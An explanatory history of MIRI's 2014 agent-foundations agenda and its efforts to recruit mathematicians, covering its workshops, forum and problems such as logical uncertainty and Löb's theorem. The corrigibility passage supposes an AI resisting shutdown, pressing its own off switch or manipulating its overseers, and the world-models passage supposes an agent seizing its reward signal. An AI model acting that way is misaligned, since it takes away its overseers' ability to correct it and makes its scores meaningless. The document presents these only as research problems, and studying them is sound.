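# MIRI's 2014–2015 technical agenda and its effect on recruiting mathematicians

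## Why MIRI set out to recruit mathematicians

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well for people. In December 2014 it published an overview, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of open mathematical problems that its researchers thought had to be solved before anyone could build such an AI safely. MIRI hoped, among other things, that the overview would bring mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists into the work. MIRI's *2018 Update* lists it as the organisation's first research agenda, under its later title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests".

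Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised reasoning and acting system should work. Researchers hope that understanding the ideal case will help them build advanced AI that they can understand and keep safe. In its documents up to 2014, MIRI mostly called this work "Friendly AI research". A Friendly AI is one that keeps humane values while it repeatedly improves itself.

### From outreach to research

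MIRI was not always a research institute. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later funded it. Until 2004 it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from late 2011 to mid-2015, wrote in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that by 2006 most of its effort was going into outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and built a readership around Less Wrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky published the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning.

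At the end of 2012 the institute gave up most of this. It sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated company, and passed its courses in rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that the institute had done enough movement-building in twelve years to "Pivot to Research".

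The new name followed in January 2013. The buyer of the Summit wanted to end the confusion between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names, but MIRI (2013) also chose the replacement with researchers in mind. Some had warned that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) said it would replace outreach with work on the mathematics of Friendly AI, where it thought it had an advantage over everyone else. It explained that Oxford and Cambridge now had institutes making the public case about AI risk, with a prestige MIRI could not match.

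At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees. Four worked in operations, and only Yudkowsky was a research fellow, MIRI's term for a full-time research employee.

Besides this core, MIRI had research associates, who worked elsewhere and contributed to its research. In an early announcement, *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, the institute described them as "not salaried staff", though it would cover expenses such as conference travel. The four associates who joined in late 2012 included a mathematics student in Vienna, a Google employee and a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin. Associates usually worked unpaid until the summer of 2015, after which MIRI paid them.

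### Turning philosophy into mathematics

MIRI's case for recruiting mathematicians rested on the hope that every vague problem in Friendly AI would eventually become tractable by being restated as math. Its April 2013 strategy divided the field's open problems into "math problems", which could be stated precisely, and "philosophy problems", which nobody yet knew how to state that way. How to work out what humanity would want on fuller reflection was a philosophy problem, while the "Löbian obstacle" was a math problem. A sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that requires proof before trusting a successor runs into trouble when the successor reasons with the same logic.

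Muehlhauser described the historical precedent in MIRI's 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. For centuries, philosophers argued over how people can learn what causes what, and some held that only experiments could show this. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that observation alone is sometimes enough.

In a standard illustration, a lawn gets wet either from rain or from a sprinkler that runs on a timer regardless of the weather. Over the whole year, knowing that it rained reveals nothing about the sprinkler. But if the lawn is wet and it did not rain, the sprinkler must have run. Under Pearl's assumptions, when two things are unrelated in general but become related once a third is held fixed, this is a sign that the third is their effect and not their cause. Engineers then wrote software that searches data for such patterns in seconds.

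Muehlhauser's example from MIRI's own work was "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that two players who know they reason alike should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Hofstadter's idea is hard to make precise because it is unclear how alike the players must be or how they would know it. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops, building on earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz, replaced the players with computer programs that can read each other's source code. One program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

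Two copies of that program cooperate, though they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. By Löb's theorem, a 1950s result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove this implication, so it can also prove the statement, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. A logician can check or extend this argument without having an opinion about the future of AI.

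Readers of work on AI risk strategy had to accept a string of contested assumptions before they could begin. Clearly stated mathematical problems had a practical advantage for recruiting because they required only the right background, and a mathematician might enjoy them whether or not they shared MIRI's worries. As evidence of this appeal, MIRI pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours of its appearing on the blog. His comment is good evidence that mathematics got MIRI a hearing, but weak evidence that anyone of his standing would take up the problems, since commenting on a blog post takes little effort.

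Muehlhauser saw a danger in the first step, from philosophy to mathematics. He thought people were good at turning mathematics into machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Able people had called it a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, explaining in a conversation that October that an AI built to reason only this way could never represent certain hypotheses that might be true.

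The warning mattered for recruiting because most of MIRI's problems had not yet got past that first step. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness*, Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, told would-be researchers that Friendly AI was "mostly a math problem" and that they should study mathematics and theoretical computer science. A colleague conceded in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophy. MIRI wanted great mathematicians anyway, to formalise the problems as well as solve them, and these tasks require different skills.

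### Whom MIRI wanted

In the October 2013 conversation, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky defended the idea that safe AI needs proofs. If a system has passed a test a thousand times, that is good evidence it will pass the next one, provided the next one is of the same sort. An AI that rewrites its own code and becomes far more capable no longer operates under the conditions in which it was tested, and each rewrite could permanently damage its goals. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world, but he wanted something as dependable as a proof at the core of self-modification.

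Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who took part, thought that formal proof could be only part of the answer, and that a system too brittle to survive a change of circumstances would fail long before it became dangerous. He also said he was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the job. These doubts are related, because if the guarantees worth having are statistical, MIRI should have been recruiting people who work on statistics and machine learning instead of mathematicians.

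Muehlhauser also preferred technical work because it attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He had already described the ideal recruit in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, written before the institute changed its name. The institute needed "superhero mathematicians" with ability at about the level of a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They had to be trustworthy, because some of the work could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and committed enough to turn down a hedge fund or Google. They also had to be altruistic, determined and unusually rational. Muehlhauser admitted that the number of such people on Earth might be close to zero.

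He proposed that the institute train them itself. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to teach, so the institute would start with people who had it, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would then give the best candidates a three-month trial.

Readers on Less Wrong objected to several parts of this plan. One asked why it seemed to have room for only one philosophically minded researcher, Yudkowsky, and who would catch his mistakes. Others thought the Olympiad was a poor filter because it missed everyone who had never entered and revealed nothing about character. A defender replied that contests do miss most talented people but produce few false positives, and that little else is available for judging people too young to have published research.

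This profile was in tension with the argument about crisp problems. According to that argument, a mathematician could help without caring about AI risk, while the superhero mathematician had to care about it more than almost anything. After a year of trying, Muehlhauser saw merit in both views. In his review of 2013 he wrote that outsiders could do much of the research as ordinary logic or computer science. He also wrote that the people who had contributed most by far thought about the problems with Friendly AI in mind, because others could work all day on a related problem that turned out to have no value for Friendly AI. So MIRI needed to present its problems in a form that outsiders could work on, and it needed some of those outsiders to come to care about AI risk. It was not doing the first well. The most common complaint from the strong researchers Muehlhauser spoke to was that the work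 was too informal or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

### The mid-2014 plan and the recruiting funnel

By mid-2014, the public debate about AI risk was going better than MIRI had expected, mostly because of other people's efforts. Muehlhauser therefore wrote in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that MIRI would spend the next six to twelve months trying to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more researchers and raise the money for both.

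The plan also explains why MIRI needed an agenda. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, had been raising the subject at AI conferences, and university institutes had been raising it publicly. Muehlhauser had heard that AI researchers were responding by asking, "What could my students and I do about it?" He took this to mean that they wanted a technical agenda, which MIRI was already developing.

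The report was second-hand, and Muehlhauser gave no names or numbers. It also came from AI researchers, while MIRI's agenda leaned heavily on logic and decision theory, so a machine learning professor asking for something to give students may have wanted something rather different. Still, the demand was plausible, and a field that could not answer such requests would have had trouble keeping anyone's attention.

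The overview of the agenda was one of eight recruiting ideas in the plan. MIRI also intended to give tutorials in many cities, partly because newcomers had struggled to contribute at its workshops, and to publish the Sequences as a book, because the people who had contributed most had read them. It would keep funding independently organised local workshops, under the name MIRIx, and SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. It was also considering cash prizes, advertisements in journals that mathematicians and computer scientists read, and a partnership with the University of California at Berkeley.

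Muehlhauser chose recruiting for MIRI over building a wider field when the two conflicted sharply. He believed that people did this research best as a full-time career, and only MIRI offered such jobs.

Recruiting soon took priority over fundraising too. MIRI had set a "stretch" target of $1.7 million for 2014 and raised about $1.24 million, and in its review of the year Muehlhauser defended the decision to let fundraising slip. He wrote that MIRI had begun 2014 with open problems to work on and "very few people available to do the work". Thirteen months earlier he had told donors that qualified researchers were available if MIRI could afford to hire them. Some of the difference may be because the earlier statement was in an appeal for funds, but more of it probably comes from the year MIRI had since spent looking for researchers.

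In the same review Muehlhauser described recruitment as a funnel with three stages: prospecting, prospect development and hiring. This is the vocabulary of fundraising, and the plan had used "donor prospecting" for the search for new supporters. Prospecting meant finding people who might one day do the research. Some of MIRI's outreach served this purpose, including Yudkowsky's novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser had called it the most common first contact among people who later gave money or did research.

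Development meant teaching those people the problems and finding out how well they worked on them. The local MIRIx groups served both stages, and a new study guide listed topics and papers for students to study. According to Muehlhauser, the main motive for the agenda overview was also to attract researchers and make the material easier to learn.

Hiring was the last step in MIRI's recruitment. When MIRI advertised for mathematical researchers in February 2014, it told candidates to apply for a place at a research workshop rather than for the job (MIRI, 2014). MIRI could watch someone work for a week at little expense, whereas a salaried researcher was a large commitment for an organisation that employed only one.

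At the time of the review in early 2015, MIRI had four full-time researchers, two of them hired in 2014, and Muehlhauser knew of several more people it might plausibly hire within two years. But he thought the research programme had grown less than he had wanted, mainly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting projects.

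## The problems the agenda offered and how it presented them

MIRI released the overview of its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), on 23 December 2014. It sets out fourteen "technical problems" in about a dozen pages, giving each a name, a statement of a few lines and a pointer to further reading. It also lists one "philosophical problem", how to act when unsure what is morally right.

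Most of the further reading was in six supporting papers, which MIRI released one at a time between autumn 2014 and early 2015. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists their subjects as corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction), decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and value learning. MIRI's web page for the set, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also lists a February 2015 annotated bibliography by Soares that summarises recent research in each area.

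That page uses the overview's later title. MIRI announced the change in July 2016, when it was about to start a second agenda, on machine learning, and needed to tell the two apart. The new title also describes the contents better, since most of the paper is about reasoning and acting in general and little is specific to superintelligent machines.

Soares and Fallenstein organised the problems around three questions: how to build an agent (a system that observes and acts) that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how its makers can keep correcting it, given that they will make mistakes, and how they can specify goals that are good for people. Eight of the fourteen problems fall under reliability and three under each of the other questions. They said they listed more problems under reliability because it had produced the most questions that researchers could already work on.

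### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein used a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell as a warning. Bird and Layzell had used a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, the program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features its designers thought relevant. A machine smarter than its makers could find far stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein thought that even extensive testing would not be enough, and that people would also need to understand exactly what problem the machine was solving.

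MIRI compared the state of the field to computer chess before 1950. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon answered this doubt in 1950 by describing a perfect player that examines every possible continuation and works backwards from the end of each game. No computer could carry this out, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program had to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description for intelligence in general, so it asked mathematicians for solutions that might need unlimited computing power.

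The comparison with Shannon's work on chess makes MIRI's position look slightly stronger than it was. Shannon knew the rules of chess and what counts as winning, whereas much of the agenda was about finding the equivalent of those rules. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often come before theory, and argued only that the order matters when mistakes could kill people.

### World-models and decision theory

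The work on realistic world-models starts from Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction that Muehlhauser thought incomplete. Ray Solomonoff imagined a predictor that receives one bit at a time from an outside world and has to guess the next. To turn this into mathematics, he had to decide which worlds are possible, how likely each is and what counts as predicting well. He allowed every computable world, treated simpler ones as more likely and scored the predictor on its guesses.

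A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is predicting, so the only possible worlds are those that contain the AI. Nobody knew how to describe that set of worlds mathematically or rank them by simplicity. The problem of "naturalized induction" was to find new definitions of the possible worlds, their probabilities and the score.

The score raised another problem once the agent could act. Marcus Hutter had extended Solomonoff's setup to agents that collect rewards through their observations. Soares and Fallenstein objected that an agent with a high score would probably have seized control of its own reward signal, so the score should depend on the state of the world. But then someone has to find the relevant things in the agent's model of the world. If the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, for example, and diamond is defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, someone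 has to find the carbon in the model. That model may be an arbitrary computer program in which nothing is labeled "carbon".

The "ontology identification" problem was to devise a method of finding the diamond anyway, one that would keep working when the agent's model of physics improved. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares describes an agent that starts out treating atoms as basic and later learns that they consist of smaller particles. If its programmers had written a fixed carbon detector, the agent might find no carbon in its new model and search for hidden "true carbon". It should instead recognise that atoms with six protons are the carbon it was looking for.

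In decision theory, the problem was how a deterministic program could work out what would happen after each available action and take the best. The program will take only one of those actions, so to evaluate the others it must reason about something that its own code rules out.

Soares's guide illustrates this with a few lines of code. A small program represents the universe, and part of it represents an agent that returns action two and gets a medium outcome. Anyone who reads the code can see that action three would lead to a high outcome. But there was no accepted theory of what it means for the agent to return "three" when its code makes it return "two".

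The gap matters more when other programs run the same calculation. If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the copy will make the same move. An agent using standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying its own, because neither player can physically affect the other. Both players therefore betray each other and do worse than if they had cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of "logical counterfactuals" that would account for the link between the players. The theory also had to cover opponents that run the same algorithm in another programming language or make the same move only 98% of the time.

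MIRI's researchers saw promising starts in programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code and in "updateless decision theory", Wei Dai's newer theory, which does better than causal reasoning on some decision problems. Neither gave a general answer. The researchers mostly asked mathematicians for definitions, and they usually called a good one "satisfactory". A newcomer to the decision theory part of the agenda therefore had no conjecture to prove, and would have had to decide, partly on philosophical grounds, whether a proposed definition was right.

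### Logical uncertainty: a digit of π

Soares and Fallenstein introduced logical uncertainty with the example of a box that contains an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may be unsure which chute because they do not know what machine is in the box. If they have the complete blueprint but no time to work through it, their uncertainty is logical. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what they know.

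The digits of π provide a cleaner example. The digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a definite number, but nobody has the computing power to find it. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that people who have to guess will give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10.

This answer violates the usual rules of probability. Two of the rules Yuan lists are that a logically certain statement has probability 1 and that equivalent statements have equal probabilities. If the digit is 7, then "the digit is 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic. For anyone who accepts those axioms, the statement is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must have probability 1 and the other nine values must have probability 0. A reasoner who obeyed the rules would therefore have to know the digit without computing it.

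In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares described two things that a more realistic reasoner should do. Write p₀ for the probability that the digit is 0, p₁ for the probability that it is 1, and so on up to p₉. The reasoner should notice that no two of these answers can both be true, which requires

p₀ + p₁ + … + p₉ ≤ 1.

It should also learn from the digits it has already seen. These are spread about evenly over the ten values, so until it has some other information about this digit it should set

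p₀ ≈ p₁ ≈ … ≈ p₉ ≈ 1/10.

MIRI was looking for one procedure that could assign probabilities to mathematical statements of every kind. The procedure would have to discover without help which statements exclude each other and which are alike. That is harder than assigning probabilities to the possible values of a single digit, which looks trivial because ten probabilities of 1/10 add up to exactly 1.

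A procedure's probabilities can easily add up to 1 without matching the frequencies of the digits. For example, a procedure could assign probability 1 to the digit being 0 without using any information from the earlier digits.

The opposite failure is harder to see. A procedure that only counts how often similar statements have turned out to be true gives "the digit is 7" a probability of 0.1. If 95% of the programs that look like a certain complicated program have halted, the procedure gives a probability of 0.95 that this one will halt. But the programmer may have designed it to halt only if the digit is 3. In that case, "the digit is 7" and "the program will halt" cannot both be true, yet their probabilities add up to 1.05.

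Logic requires a lower total but does not determine which probability should change. Lowering either the program's probability to 0.9 or the digit's to 0.05 would remove the contradiction, but the second change would discard what the procedure had learned about π. The sensible probability for the program is 0.1, and the procedure can reach it only by combining the logical connection with the observed frequency of 3s.

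By April 2016 MIRI had one algorithm that respected logical relations and another that learned frequencies. The first came from attempts to combine logic with probability theory. The second came from a branch of machine learning and predicted the results of large computations from those of small ones. The methods behind each algorithm did not seem to help with the other's task. That September, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presented a method that achieves both in the long run.

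The original overview was much less definite about what a solution should do. It asked how a limited reasoner could approximate a probability distribution over complete theories, which settle every statement as true or false without contradiction, and what probabilities such a reasoner should start from. Hutter and others had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown that no algorithm could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it was unclear which properties were desirable and which were possible. A mathematician who took up the problem in early 2015 would first have had to help work out the requirements. MIRI needed more than a year to state them as simply as in the π example.

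### Vingean reflection: why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

If people build an AI that builds a better one, a great deal depends on how well the first AI judges its successor. The first AI needs a general argument that the successor's reasoning is sound, because it cannot work out in advance what the successor will do in every situation. A successor it could predict that completely would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had named this point the "Vingean principle" after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines more intelligent than themselves.

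Soares and Fallenstein studied the question in formal logic because engineers already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Choose a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem, which also explains why two copies of LaVictoire's program cooperate, is then

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.

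Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over control to a more capable successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. S(a) stands for "action a is safe".

1. The agent knows that the successor acts only on proofs. If the successor takes action a, the system can prove S(a), so □S(a) holds.
2. The agent needs to conclude that a really is safe. For this it has to prove □S(a) → S(a), meaning "if there is a proof that a is safe, then a is safe".
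3. It cannot predict which actions the successor will choose, so it needs such a proof for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever the agent can prove □S(a) → S(a), it can also prove S(a) directly.
5. The agent can therefore rely on the successor's proofs only for actions that it could have proved safe without the successor's help.

This defeats the purpose of having a successor, which was supposed to find safe actions that the agent could not have checked in advance.

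Letting the system assume that everything it proves is true does not help, because the assumption makes the system inconsistent. It covers even false statements, so the system can prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, this amounts to saying that 2 + 2 = 5 is not provable. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. It is then inconsistent and can prove anything, including that every action is safe. Readers worked through this case in the comments on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a primer for new researchers that LaVictoire published in 2015.

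MIRI's researchers knew some ways around the obstacle, but each had a drawback. An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms if the agent's own axioms can prove the weaker ones consistent. A self-improving machine would then become mathematically weaker with each generation. Other solutions let an agent trust its successors too much. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent puts off a task forever because at every step it can prove that a later version of itself will do it.

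Soares and Fallenstein accepted that a practical AI would probably not reason by formal proof, but replied that many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early attempts to replace proof with probability. Whatever the problem's relevance to real machines, a logician could see at once what the difficulty was, which was not true of most of the agenda. The goal was less clear, because they asked how agents could gain "very high confidence" in similar agents without specifying what kind of confidence would be enough.

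### Error tolerance and value specification

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone changes it. MIRI used the word "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates with correction anyway, and its researchers had reduced the problem of building one to a small test case, the "shutdown problem". The agent in this test case has a utility function, which scores every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Suppose it expects 10 if it keeps working and 5 if someone presses its off switch. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 15, it has a reason to press the switch itself.

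The "utility indifference" problem was to find a utility function that an agent would exchange for another on demand, without any incentive to cause or prevent the exchange. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had a partial solution. Of the agenda's problems, this one probably looked most like ordinary applied mathematics, since people can check a proposed function for unwanted incentives. But solving it would not have settled the shutdown problem. As Soares pointed out in the guide, someone would still have to define "shutting down" so that the agent could not satisfy the definition in some perverse way.

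The "domesticity" problem was to define low impact, so that designers could give an AI an incentive to change the world as little as possible. Low impact is hard to define because an AI's memory is physical, so it alters the world merely by computing. It also influences its programmers, whose actions have unpredictable effects.

Even a reliable and correctable agent needs good goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write down everything people want, so the agent would have to learn it. They described training data that labels scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering people "bad". The simplest lesson might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the agent might then build smiling dummies.

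The "ambiguity identification" problem was to find where the training data give no information, so that the agent could ask. The agent would also need to know which questions are worth asking. Soares's guide describes a system that spends three weeks checking whether people still matter at other altitudes or when the wind blows. Its operators have stopped paying attention by the time it asks whether smiling figures should be acting of their own will.

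Two other problems concerned the models such an agent would need. It had to model the world at several levels, from raw sensor data up to the things people care about. It also had to model its operator accurately enough to extract their preferences, while treating the operator as a part of the world like any other. This part of the agenda also raised the problem of moral uncertainty, on which Soares and Fallenstein mostly referred readers to philosophers. They first called this part "The Value Learning Problem" and renamed it "Value Specification" in the retitled version (Soares and Fallenstein 2014).

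### How Soares and Fallenstein chose the problems

The first version of the overview explains near the end why MIRI chose these problems. The retitled version moves this explanation to the introduction, a better place for readers deciding whether to continue.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded and focused, and that people could not safely delegate to machines. They called a topic tractable if it contained concrete open problems on which someone could make progress immediately. They ruled out most of the work of making a smarter-than-human system safe, because nobody had a design for one, and kept to questions that almost any such system would raise.

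An uncrowded topic was one that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research might not resolve. Program verification uses proofs to show that software does what its designers intended. Soares and Fallenstein called it "absolutely crucial" but left it out because it already had an active research community.

MIRI called a topic focused if it would help people build safe systems in particular, and not just more capable ones. Some readers had told MIRI that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory. MIRI agreed that progress on these topics could make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind, but argued that a careless builder could manage with poorly understood rules of thumb, while anyone who wanted justified confidence in a system would need the theory. Whether this is true depends on how people eventually build such systems, which nobody knew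 in 2014.

The criterion about delegation came from the expectation that AI would eventually do much of the research itself. People could leave the problem of improving an AI's vision to the AI, which would have an incentive to solve it because better vision helps with almost any goal. They could not leave corrigibility to a machine that had an incentive to manipulate them. Soares and Fallenstein also thought it risky to delegate any task before people understood exactly what the task was. Someone who knows the ideal rule for revising beliefs can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone who doesn't can only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and hope the machine finds them.

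These criteria have mixed consequences for recruiting. Tractable problems attract newcomers, and a student can reach the frontier of an uncrowded field quickly. But a field that few people study has few textbooks, teachers or journals, and no established view of what counts as a good result. MIRI left out verification because it was already an established field, with textbooks, teachers, journals and agreed standards. None of the criteria concerned how easily an outsider could tell whether a problem had been solved.

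### The research guide

The overview was meant to persuade people that the problems were worth solving, while the research guide was for people who already agreed and needed the background. Soares, who had become a MIRI researcher after working through Louie Helm's list of courses, replaced that list with the guide in late 2014. The guide was shorter because it covered only what the research directly required.

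Soares's guide was for students who hoped to join MIRI and for professionals in other fields. Experienced mathematicians could skip it and begin with the agenda. He advised everyone else to learn some basic subjects first, in any order, though he recommended starting with set theory. He also listed computability and logic, probability theory, and inference in probabilistic models. MIRI later added statistics and machine learning, partly because of its second agenda.

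After the basics, readers chose one topic to study in depth. The version on MIRI's website follows the agenda's order of topics and gives a reading list for each, usually beginning with the supporting paper. Decision theory also required some game theory and provability logic, the study of the □ in Löb's theorem. Vingean reflection required first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. Corrigibility was so new that a reader could catch up by reading "a paper or two".

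The guide also lists subjects that might be useful, from linear algebra to topology and category theory, but Soares did not want people to study for the sake of it. "Please do not grind away," he wrote, and he told anyone who found a topic dull to try another. This makes the guide practical for a good undergraduate working alone, but it is less practical closer to current research, where the reading is largely blog posts and technical reports. Soares warned that many of the reports did not explain their motivation well.

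According to the guide, people usually joined MIRI either by coming to a workshop and getting to know the researchers or by making progress on the agenda independently and telling MIRI about it. Soares thought the quickest way to begin contributing was to solve an open problem from MIRI's research forum and post the answer there.

### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

Many of the forum's first users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on Less Wrong. Less Wrong had drawbacks as a place to send academics, who wondered why its users also discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Fallenstein opened the new forum in late 2014 with a post titled *Welcome!*. Anyone could read the forum, but only invited users could post or comment.

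Fallenstein hoped the forum would help MIRI share its results faster. Many remained unpublished because explaining why they mattered took much longer than writing up the mathematics. Researchers could leave out that explanation when writing for readers who knew the background. This saved time for people already involved but didn't help mathematicians who were new to the subject.

MIRI publicly launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 18 March 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) describes it as a place for technical discussion of the agenda and similar problems. Its founders took advice from the creators of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and gave the forum a similar system of graded privileges.

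Outsiders could now contribute by signing in with a Facebook account and submitting a link to work they had published elsewhere. At first only full members could see the link. Members could reply to it once one of them had "liked" it, and it became visible to everyone after two likes. Outsiders who submitted good work of their own could become members, and then post directly, comment and like other people's contributions.

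LaVictoire wrote in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that moderators might close discussions that strayed too far from MIRI's research. General machine learning was off-topic unless someone applied it to a relevant problem, as were existential risk, human rationality and even general mathematical logic. A visiting logician would therefore have found none of Less Wrong's distractions, but would have had little to discuss before learning MIRI's problems.

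The forum posts required a lot of background knowledge. One of them, *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, turns the problem of trusting a successor into a few lines of code. Each agent in a series can continue, quit or explode, and takes the action with the highest payoff that it can prove it will get. The sensible course is to keep continuing, but the post starts with a case in which the agents fail to trust one another. A reader who knows some logic can follow the code, but would need to know the Vingean reflection paper to follow the post's comparison of the two setups. Soares conceded in the guide that forum posts could be "quite opaque", since the forum's main purpose was to let researchers who already understood each other discuss unfinished results.

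## The research workshops

A newcomer who found MIRI's forum opaque could get the missing explanations in person at a research workshop. The workshops began before the agenda. In the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy (transcript on Open Philanthropy's website), Yudkowsky said MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and to leave community growth to the Center for Applied Rationality as far as possible. MIRI held seven workshops between November 2012 and May 2014, most about a week long, where small groups worked on open problems. It held six more between May and August 2015, each of which lasted three days and introduced outsiders to a single topic from the agenda.

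### The first seven workshops

MIRI's workshops began as an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky spent a week working on the Löbian obstacle with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and two Google employees, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. The four found a way around this limit by showing that a system that assigns probabilities to its sentences can describe those probabilities almost exactly. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a page of rosters and summaries, calls the result non-constructive, meaning that the proof shows suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them.

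The week went well enough for MIRI to build its 2013 research around workshops. In April, twelve people met for three weeks and tried as many open problems as they could, so that MIRI could learn which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. Only five could stay the whole time. The other four workshops that year each lasted a week, covered fewer topics and had eight to thirteen people. The November workshop took place in Oxford at the Future of Humanity Institute, a university centre that studied large-scale risks.

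Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials. MIRI hoped the workshops would help it find people to hire, make progress on its problems, and make those problems better known among researchers. Muehlhauser thought they had succeeded at all three, but the researchers who learned about the problems did less independent work on them afterward than he had hoped. This was not because they disliked the workshops. When MIRI asked first-time guests how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10, the median answer was 8.5.

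MIRI (2013) asked anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply to its workshops, even people who could not make the announced dates. Between June and December 2013 it received 227 serious applications. By the end of the year it had processed 180 of them and judged 60 applicants promising. Twenty-three of the 60 attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so the open call was already bringing in new people a year before the agenda appeared.

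The rosters for the seven workshops list Yudkowsky and 34 other people. Fourteen of those 34 came more than once, and Christiano and Fallenstein came five times each. Nobody was new at the seventh workshop, in May 2014. MIRI (2014) described the participants as "all veterans of past workshops" and took applications only for future ones. The workshops had begun partly as a search for talent but had become a meeting of people who already knew one another. The next workshop on the list took place a year later.

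Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three held a faculty post, and almost all were under thirty. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced guests, partly because they would know more of the existing results.

A theorem by Will Sawin of Princeton, from the July 2013 workshop, illustrates the problem. It concerns machines that learn mathematics from examples. Goldbach's conjecture makes a claim about every even number above 2, and a computer can check the claim for any one of them. Logicians call statements of this form Π₁. The twin prime conjecture, which claims that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two, has a more complicated form called Π₂. Sawin studied assignments of probabilities that respect logic and that a computer can approximate ever more closely. He proved that any such assignment that gives probability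 1 to every true Π₁ statement must give probability 0 to some true Π₂ statements. A machine that fully learns general laws from their instances will therefore rule out some other truths.

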